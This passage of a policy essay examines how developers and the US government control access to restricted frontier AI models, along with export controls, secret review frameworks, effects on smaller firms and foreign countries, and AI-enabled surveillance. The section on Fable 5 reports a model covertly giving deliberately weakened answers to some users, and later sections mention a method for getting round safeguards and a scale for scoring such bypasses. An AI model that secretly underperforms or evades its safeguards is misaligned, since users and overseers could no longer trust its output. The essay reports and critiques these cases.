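On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in Annex A of his letter, or to their foreign employees. The controls stayed in place for every organisation that the administration hadn't approved. In the letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. An organisation on the list could lose access without doing anything wrong, which is close to what Pettit means by domination.

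Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users getting round a filter. Officials knew who the organisations in Annex A were, and those organisations had no filter to get round.

OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group the same day. Accounts differ on how the group was chosen. The Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved, which OpenAI hadn't named. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

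OpenAI acknowledged that it had limited the release at the government's request. A company in that position would probably drop any customer officials objected to, even if it only showed them its customer list and didn't need their approval. Outsiders can't tell whether officials objected to anyone.

OpenAI complied but objected, writing that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

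No known order compelled OpenAI to wait. The order of 2 June made cooperation voluntary, and the export controls applied only to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's main product offline, so it had good reason not to treat a government request as optional.

The government also continued to influence which of Anthropic's partners got access after the legal controls ended. Commerce lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations that officials had approved, and was still coordinating with the government about access for the other Glasswing members, American and foreign. It had also promised designated officials advance copies of its threat reports, computing power for government research, and early access to future models that significantly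 advance capabilities relevant to national security.

### Gold Eagle

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over the choice of partners through a new cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle. Other outlets differed on how far the change had gone. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described it as already in force, with government approval required for the partner lists of both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Quartz (2026) wrote that the administration was "moving to take control" and that the programme would create a central body to select partners. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* said only that future releases could require approval.

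A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' AI releases and told CNBC that its dealings with them were voluntary. The denial doesn't fully address the report, because both could be true if developers stayed free to release a model to everyone but needed officials' agreement on who received it early. The June order openly provides for officials to help choose those early recipients.

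The June order also provides for a clearinghouse, through which section 2(d) has officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the flaws and distribute patches. That section does not let the clearinghouse decide who may use a model. If Gold Eagle does decide this, the nearest basis in the order is the voluntary selection of partners in section 3(b).

Later events don't support the strongest version of CNBC's story, at least as a lasting arrangement. Anthropic's October rules mention joint review with the government only for the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Officials may still informally influence decisions on the lower tiers, as they did in June.

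### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review in detail, and they finished on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds were classified, and the White House also kept the framework itself private, although it was not classified.

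Officials briefed invited companies on the White House's AI framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it. Uninvited companies didn't know what the framework contained, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Various officials would take part, so no single agency would be responsible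 for the result.

Such vague definitions give officials a lot of discretion. A developer that doesn't know whether its model counts as state-of-the-art has to ask, because the threshold is classified. Excluding open models limits the government's control, since anyone can still download them. But some people in the industry told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

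People with differing political views criticised the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

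In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured incumbents because the firms that had read the rules were mostly large. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the framework. Neither the framework nor the criteria for partners seems to have been released since.

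The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about trusted-partner membership, which it described as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The term "trusted partner" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Anthropic and OpenAI already used it for organisations they had chosen themselves, while under the June order it means organisations that developers and officials choose together. A firm could therefore be a trusted partner of OpenAI without knowing whether the government considered it one.

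### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and strong internal controls.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The agreement carries no penalties for missing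 a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

An outside auditor could make developers' safety claims more credible. But the reported commitments concern how a company controls its models, so an auditor could find those controls excellent without asking why a particular hospital or security firm could not get access. The Accord also does not limit the government's choices.

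### How the three gatekeepers compare

No programme yet grants access entirely by a published rule that anyone may meet. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which Neowin contrasted with Anthropic's small group, moved in that direction. The Defense Access tier in Anthropic's October programme also comes close, but Anthropic writes the rule, judges who meets it and can change it.

| Gatekeeper | Example | Who can be refused | Grounds | Appeal |
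|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer choosing partners | Project Glasswing | Anyone it doesn't invite | Importance of the organisation's software, its security, and the developer's judgement | No formal decision to contest |
| Government approving partners | Annex A | Anyone not on the list; those on it can lose their place at any time | Risk that the model reaches the wrong people; changed circumstances | None in the June order; little court review of export controls |
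| Published rule | Defense Access, approximately | Applicants who fail the checks | Stated requirements on identity and use | Applicants can point to the rule, but the developer judges |

The table understates the difference in appeals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on civilian export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution, but it generally can't ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough. An applicant rejected by one developer can at least apply to a competitor, but if the government controls several developers' lists, a refusal may apply to all of them.

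Anthropic's current programme combines all three arrangements across its tiers. Discretion increases with the danger of the work, as the differential access framework would recommend. This makes the rules least predictable for the capabilities that give users the greatest advantage.

Developers and the US government largely control who gets access, while the other organisations with access have little control over who else gets it. A power company in Glasswing couldn't admit or exclude anyone, and neither could Microsoft or Google, but large partners can influence the rules. Amazon's report led the government to act against Fable 5, although nothing suggests that Amazon wanted customers to lose access. Three developers saw the draft of the government's framework when most of the industry couldn't.

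Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are also drafting a standard with Anthropic for judging how serious a way round a model's safeguards is. The current proposal scores each method on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker public models could do the same work. A published scale would make a sudden shutdown easier to challenge. But if governments used it, the companies writing it would benefit from lenient scoring, which would keep their products on sale.

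### The case for official discretion

Governments have three main arguments for making these decisions case by case and partly in secret. The first is speed. The June directive took effect within hours, while a hearing might have taken weeks. If Amazon had found a method that unlocked the model's full hacking ability, waiting could have given attackers time to use that method.

Secrecy also protects the tests. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could aim to score just below it. Public test questions could end up in training data, and a model might then score well because it had seen the answers. Attackers could learn from the questions too.

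Finally, a state may know things that developers don't. Suppose a small security company applies for access, passes every identity check and has a good record, but an intelligence agency knows from an informant that a foreign intelligence service secretly controls the company. The agency can tell the developer to refuse, but explaining why could expose the informant. A published rule would admit this company unless it allowed secret objections.

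The events of June support the argument from speed better than the other two arguments. The information came from Amazon, a private company, and Anthropic could test it after receiving the report. Acting fast also did harm. The directive cut off defenders, and Axios reported that it weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. If officials had given Anthropic the evidence first, the company might have blocked the method without withdrawing either model.

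These arguments also justify only some of the secrecy. They support classifying test questions and protecting an informant, but they are poor reasons to hide what counts as a trusted partner, how to apply or how many applicants officials have turned down, because an attacker could not use that information to break into anything.

Many critics accept that the government should have some power over access. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to require public disclosure and allow courts to review the decision. Anthropic similarly demands a process set by law. The disagreement is mainly over who can check the government's decision afterwards.

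### Favouritism and political motive

A gatekeeper that doesn't have to give reasons can reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines two ways this could happen. In one, the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one company's model but approves a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. There's no evidence that either has happened, but because the list of partners and the criteria are both secret, the public might not find out if it did.

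Several facts make a political motive for the June directive plausible. The administration was already feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The day after the directive, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant only security, but the word could also cover a model's political opinions.

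Some outsiders also thought the technical case was weak. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet the government took no known action against that model. This might be a double standard, but Fable 5 was built on a more capable model, and officials may have feared that a method that had bypassed its safeguards once could be extended to more dangerous tasks.

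Other evidence suggests the directive was not a vendetta against Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and has invested in it. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had added a specific technical fix. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration but still had to limit its next model. OpenAI had been discussing that release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding.

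Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI received a request. Politics could explain the difference, but so could timing, because Fable 5 was already public when the concern arose, whereas OpenAI could still change its plans. Trump's allies also disagreed. After the request to OpenAI, Sacks warned that restricting advanced models departed from the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

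So officials who were in open conflict with a company could shut down its main products without publishing their evidence, though the record doesn't show that the conflict was their reason. Companies may adapt to that power whatever the motive was. During the talks over Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background and a co-founder met Lutnick instead. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this helped reduce friction.

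## Effects on smaller firms, independent researchers and other countries

Organisations without access to restricted defensive AI can lose in three ways. Their systems may stay less secure than those of organisations that have access, they may lose business to those organisations, and if they come to rely on someone else's model, the supplier may cut them off. Each loss needs its own evidence, because a secure firm can still lose customers and a country that has access now can lose it later.

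### Two firms with 100 flaws each

Suppose two firms each have 100 flaws in the software they use. Seventy are in shared software, such as operating systems and browsers, and 30 are in code the firm wrote itself. A restricted programme removes 60% of the flaws in whatever it scans. The makers of the shared software are members and send their patches to everyone. Only one of the two firms is a member, and it scans its own code.

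| Firm | Flaws in shared software | Flaws in its own code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm at the start | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Member | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Outsider | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Outsider that removes 30% of the flaws in its own code with a public model | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| Outsider that installs only half of the shared patches | 49 | 30 | 79 |

The member is left with 40 flaws and the outsider with 58. Both are safer than before, but a gap of 18 flaws has opened between them, all of it in the outsider's own code. Exclusion therefore does the most harm to firms that write a lot of software and the least to those that buy nearly all of it.

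A small water utility might have 100 flaws, 95 of them in shared software. If it installed every patch, it would have 43 flaws left, only three more than a member of the programme. If it had nobody to look after its computers and installed only half of the patches, it would have about 72 left. A part-time technician would help that utility far more than joining the programme.

In the example, all flaws are equally dangerous, and attackers who study published patches are left out. Such attackers can make those who are slow to install the patches less safe for a while.

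### Towns, hospitals and small banks

In May 2026, security officials from more than a dozen US states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently asking to join projects that test new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026). When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it acknowledged that power, water and healthcare, some of the most exposed industries, hadn't been well represented among its first partners.

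Many of these organisations couldn't have done much with the model. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that works with local governments, told Axios that a town's head of IT might also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. Some local bodies weren't seeking access, because they had no staff to act on the results. In a survey released in April, 63% of state information security chiefs said they weren't confident that their state could protect the data of its agencies and public universities. This weakness predates any restriction on models, and wider access alone wouldn't fix it.

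OpenAI's approach is to reach small hospitals, school districts and utilities through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients. TechInformed points out that this moves risk to the intermediaries. They use remote management tools to access their clients' machines, and attackers abuse the same tools. The security firm Guardz found that such abuse accounted for 26% of the threats it detected on clients' devices. A hospital that buys protection this way gains expertise it couldn't hire itself, but it has to trust a supplier that can reach its whole network.

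Banks have a more informal version of the same arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported in May that only a handful of the largest US lenders had Mythos, and that they were warning smaller banks about what it found. In ProSight's *A call to action with Mythos in view*, some community bankers said they would treat the big banks as "canaries in the coal mine". The warnings help with flaws in products that many banks use, but not with flaws in code that only one small bank runs, and small banks hear only what their larger competitors choose to pass on. GARP (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about access.

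Not every small bank expected to suffer. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank argued in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that his bank competes on the speed of its decisions. If a model finds flaws in three hours instead of three months, a bank that can also act in three hours has the advantage. Large banks have more money for repairs, but also more old systems and more people who must approve a change.

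### Open-source maintainers and independent researchers

Delayed access to the model affected curl, a well-run open-source project. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. He accepted and signed a contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. Eventually somebody who already had the model ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results on 6 May.

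The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for real vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and that anyone with time can now find security flaws with ordinary modern models.

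Curl is an unusually hard case for any scanner, though, because developers have tested it for decades and, as Stenberg notes, earlier AI tools had already found the easy bugs. Exclusion probably did curl little harm, but it could have done much more to a neglected library with fewer resources. By late May, independent security firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical in open-source software. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical.

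Open-source projects have since come to face almost no barrier to entry. In late October another curl maintainer applied to Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, which examines critical open-source code on Anthropic's own machines, and the project was accepted within days. The scanner then reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five of them as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and that 36 were ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The reports were useful, but the team spent days on them, and Stenberg says curl may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

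Supporters of Glasswing see it as correcting an older inequality. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that only organisations with large budgets could afford advanced security tools, while maintainers of vital free software had to manage alone. Free scans, usage credits and $4 million in grants help those maintainers more than the market did, but the donor decides how much to give and when to stop.

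Independent researchers could not apply for access to Mythos-class models until October, a wait about as long as open-weight models take to catch up in hacking ability. In the meantime, those who mainly look for flaws could join OpenAI's much larger programme, but OpenAI allowed only a smaller group to use its models to run exploits against live systems.

### Competition for security work

Unlike a water utility, a small security company competes with members of the programme. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first Glasswing partners, and the identity management company Okta joined in June. ABI Research's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* describes giving the largest security and software companies early access as practical. Those companies protect huge numbers of customers, but they also bid against smaller firms. A buyer who has read about Mythos may ask every bidder whether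 it has access to the model.

A small firm could lose business for years because of a competitor's short head start. If a hospital signs a three-year contract with a firm that already has access, a regional competitor that gets access six months later must wait another two and a half years to compete for that client.

Smaller firms losing contracts is a risk rather than a measured effect, and experience at curl is evidence against it. AISLE and ZeroPath, two young companies, produced useful results there before Mythos Preview existed, so a small firm can evidently sell good security work without the restricted model. Firms that simulate attacks depend more on the model.

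Since October, any security team has been able to apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic requires a second approval for client work, which is a greater burden for small companies. A company of four people has no compliance department to handle the paperwork, as a large vendor does, so its staff have to do it in place of paid work.

Security markets were already concentrated in one sense. A Federal Reserve study from November 2025, quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, found that nearly all major US financial institutions share many critical services from the same cloud and cybersecurity firms. The study concerns shared dependence rather than market share. Because it predates Mythos, it also provides no evidence on whether restricted access has helped the leading vendors grow. When banks share a supplier, one member's repair protects many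 of them at once, but a single failure at the supplier can also reach them all.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it limited how much the model would help people building rival models. The 319-page report on Fable 5's safety tests disclosed that if the system detected a request about frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a large model, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user.

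*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which lists three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's request before the model received it, use "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or switch on a small trained adjustment to the model. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

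Only the limit on frontier development was invisible to users. They could always see when the safeguards for distillation, cybersecurity and biology had acted. Some later accounts, including the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), wrongly describe the hidden limit as one on distillation.

Anthropic cited safety, saying it worried about speeding up developers who would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban with software would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it.

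Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy lent credibility to the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others, so that "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases."

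By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. According to its revised *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), when a limit applies in the company's apps, an older Opus model now answers and the user gets a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have the older model answer instead.

The reversal dealt with the deception but left the restriction in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks this is the right result. He sees it as legitimate for a company to refuse to help its competitors build frontier models, even for partly commercial reasons, and thinks the serious mistake was hiding the refusal. This is persuasive for an ordinary product, since nobody expects a carmaker to lend its factory to a rival, but less so if only a few companies have the best tools for building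 the next generation of tools. Howard's objection applies equally to visible and hidden limits.

The 0.03% figure doesn't measure how much harm the policy could have done, because so few people train frontier models that a rule aimed at all of them would still affect a tiny share of traffic. The policy also restricted the work an outsider would need to do to stop depending on Anthropic. But rivals had plenty of other help. OpenAI and Google don't need Claude to build their models, and Chinese developers have kept releasing open-weight models that trail the frontier by months.

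Secrecy about weakened answers would have harmed defenders too. A poor answer normally helps a researcher see, for example, that an idea is bad or a question is unclear, but not if the developer may have weakened the answer on purpose. Similarly, a clean scan reassures a security team only if the team trusts that the developer didn't weaken the model.

### Which countries got Mythos

Almost all the launch partners that Anthropic named in April were American. Anthropic didn't name the organisations that joined in June, but the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* listed their countries, citing one person familiar with the matter. The countries were Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea. The new members included Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom,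 the payments network Swift and the securities depository Euroclear.

A country may be on this list because a company there had access, even if its government did not. Most of these countries are rich, most are American allies, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Anthropic chose organisations by how many people an attack on their software could affect. Big software makers and financial networks are mostly in rich countries, so this criterion would produce much of the pattern without any political intent. People in Nigeria or Peru will benefit when Samsung fixes security flaws in its phones, but code that only Nigerian banks or Peruvian ministries run is not scanned.

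Allies also had to wait. In mid-April, Anthropic's regional head said British financial institutions would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But at the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said UK banks had still not settled their access, GARP reported. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the European Union got the model about two months after the first American organisations, and partly blames European leaders for not negotiating guaranteed early access when they could have.

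### Reactions to the withdrawal

Ten days after the expansion, the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. European politicians who usually disagree called for AI that Europe controls, among them Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European Commission was more restrained and warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

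France's official advisory body on AI took the episode as proof that the United States has a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) compares it to two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. The council wants European governments to buy European products and to reserve part of their public computing power for developing frontier models. It also warns that data centres in France wouldn't solve the problem, because an American company could still switch off the model running in them.

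*The Anthropic episode*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, rejects the idea that the cutoff was aimed at Europe. It points out that Americans lost the models too, and that officials may have turned to export controls only because no other legal tool was ready. That is probably right about the motive, but a European company that loses a model has the same problem whatever Washington intended. Foreign Glasswing members also waited longer than approved American ones to get Mythos 5 back.

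The direct damage seems to have been small. AI Frontiers noted at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and could do most of the same work, that open models were only months behind, and that European public services hadn't yet built much on American models. It also correctly expected the ban to end early. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without models that carried such security risks. That would be a good argument if attackers had lost the models too, but defenders who give up a model while attackers develop their own fall behind.

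### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, offers a theory of how states use this kind of dependence. Newcomers to a global network tend to connect to whatever is already best connected, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Trade and the internet therefore spread power less widely than one might expect. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions capable of using that authority.

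*Weaponized interdependence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises two ways a state can exploit its control of a network hub. It can gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). The payments network Swift has served both purposes. After the attacks of September 2001 the United States searched its records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 Swift disconnected Iranian banks under Western sanctions.

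Restricted AI fits the theory well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, and they run their strongest models on machines they control. The June directive was a clear chokepoint, and US export law provided the institutional basis for it.

Hosted models could also create a panopticon. When a foreign bank or ministry sends its code to one, the developer's computers process a description of its weaknesses. A government with legal power over the developer might demand those records and learn which flaws haven't been repaired. This is an inference from the theory, not a reported event, but it gives foreign governments good reason to be careful about what they scan. They could avoid sending the results to a foreign developer by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

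The June ban wasn't a full case of weaponization, however. Washington asked nothing of Europe in return for access, and the ban hurt American customers along with foreign ones. To coerce another country, a state needs to be able to cut off that country alone and offer to restore access in exchange for something. A list of approved users, like the one the Commerce Department drew up later that month, would make such targeting much easier than the ban on all foreigners did.

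Hubs can also work against the state that exploits them. *Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) argues that the United States is now experiencing the treatment it has given others. AI has several chokepoints outside American control. AI Frontiers lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as essential to the chip supply, and suggests that Europe could gain leverage by hosting computing power that American developers badly need. If the United States cut off those countries for long, it would endanger the supply of components its own AI companies rely on.

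### Whether customers leave

Each use of a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The Stimson Center warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI if they think the United States could withdraw its models at will. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work at a fraction of the price, and that middle powers should plan how they would leave a supplier before they choose one. Poorer countries have the strongest financial reason to switch. Stimson notes that they can adapt open models cheaply to local languages and needs, while closed models cost more and are harder to adapt. In Nigeria, News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026) treated the June events as the start of a divide in access to frontier AI.

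These warnings and advice do not show how many customers switched providers, and interviews with European executives suggest that most did not. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the risk of a cut-off seriously before that weekend, and that cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty to most executives he speaks to. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of organisations also put cost and performance first. Among British organisations, 46% said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market.

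A European firm might worry about being cut off from an American model and still keep using it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is worth €50,000 a year more to the firm than the best alternative, and that a cut-off would cost the firm €200,000 if it were unprepared. The firm should switch only if it expects a cut-off more than once every four years on average. Suppose it can also keep a second model ready for €10,000 a year, which reduces the loss from a cut-off to €40,000. The backup is worth buying once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds about 6%. With the backup, the firm has no reason to drop the American model even if it expects a cut-off almost every year.

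So a brief cut-off is more likely to make customers add a supplier than abandon one. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, recommends using several suppliers in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026), where he defines sovereignty as the ability to evaluate, choose and combine many models. The American supplier keeps its revenue but loses some of its power, because its withdrawal would now cost the customer €40,000 instead of €200,000.

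Security teams find it harder than other users to prepare a backup model. An older model is good enough for writing emails or summarising contracts, but defenders may most need to write exploits in the months when only the newest models do it well. Building a frontier alternative is far more expensive. AI Frontiers notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still hadn't matched OpenAI or Anthropic.

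Chinese open-weight models only partly reduce other countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. China can't switch off a copy that already runs on a computer abroad, but a Chinese developer could stop publishing the weights of newer models, or its government could tell it to. If a country moved all its security work to these models, the United States could no longer cut off its access, but the country would still depend on Chinese developers for newer models.

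## Surveillance and the power of the state over citizens

Citizens can't choose a different police force, whereas a company that distrusts its AI supplier can find a second one. A state can also act on better analysis by arresting people, deporting them or refusing them visas. The second premise of the entrenchment argument, that holders can convert their advantage into further power, is therefore most plausible for governments.

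Suppose that only the police and their contractors have a model that can search the phone, payment and message records of a city of a million people. Many states have collected such records for years but never had enough people to read them. If an analyst can read 2,000 short messages a day, reading a million in a day takes 500 analysts. A model could process the same messages for about $800, assuming 100 tokens per message and a price of $8 per million tokens, the lowest listed for Mythos 5.2.

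### What surveillance theory adds

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault drew on the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a tower. A guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see whether he is there, so they behave as if he were always watching.

Residents of the imagined city are in a similar position once analysis becomes cheap, because they can no longer reasonably expect that nobody will ever read their messages. Exclusive control makes them even less certain, because no outsider can run the system to find out what it can infer. The comparison holds only if residents know that surveillance is possible, as Foucault's prisoners know about the tower. A completely secret programme doesn't change anyone's conduct, though the police can still act on what it finds.

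In *The Surveillant Assemblage* (2000), the sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson described modern surveillance as many separate systems rather than a single watchtower. Shops, banks, hospitals and police run these systems for their own purposes, but joining their records produces a "data double" of a person. A parking payment, a phone signal and a café bill each reveal little, but together they may show that a civil servant met a reporter.

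Haggerty and Ericson also argued that surveillance had become less hierarchical, since powerful people now leave records too and bystanders can film the police. A model that only the state could run would reverse part of this change, because a newspaper might have thousands of hours of protest footage and no way to search it. Open-weight models already let journalists do some of this searching, so the records the state holds give it a more durable advantage than exclusive access to a model.

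David Lyon, another sociologist, focused more on what organisations do after they identify someone. In *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003), he described how they sort people into categories and treat each one differently. Suppose 100 people in the city are planning violence. The police system flags 90 of them, but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are planning violence. If outsiders can't test the system, someone who loses a job or a visa because it wrongly flagged them will struggle to prove the mistake.

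In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the legal scholar Neil Richards identified two harms of surveillance. It can discourage people from exploring unpopular ideas, which damages what he calls intellectual privacy, the freedom to read, think and communicate unwatched. It also gives the watcher power to blackmail, persuade or discriminate against the person watched. The second harm is close to domination in Pettit's sense, since an official who holds a politician's private messages has power over her even if he never mentions them.

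### Government uses in 2025 and 2026

The United States has built parts of such a system for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking who leaves. Wired reported in January 2026 that ICE was also using Palantir's tools to sort tips from the public, with a language model writing the summaries. The same month 404 Media described a third Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. Some of the addresses came from the health department, an example of the data joining that Haggerty and Ericson described. People who gave an address to get medical care had no reason to expect this use.

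Governments can also use AI to search for people by their political opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The user had wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, so that the authorities would have early warning of travel by Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, and other people they considered high-risk.

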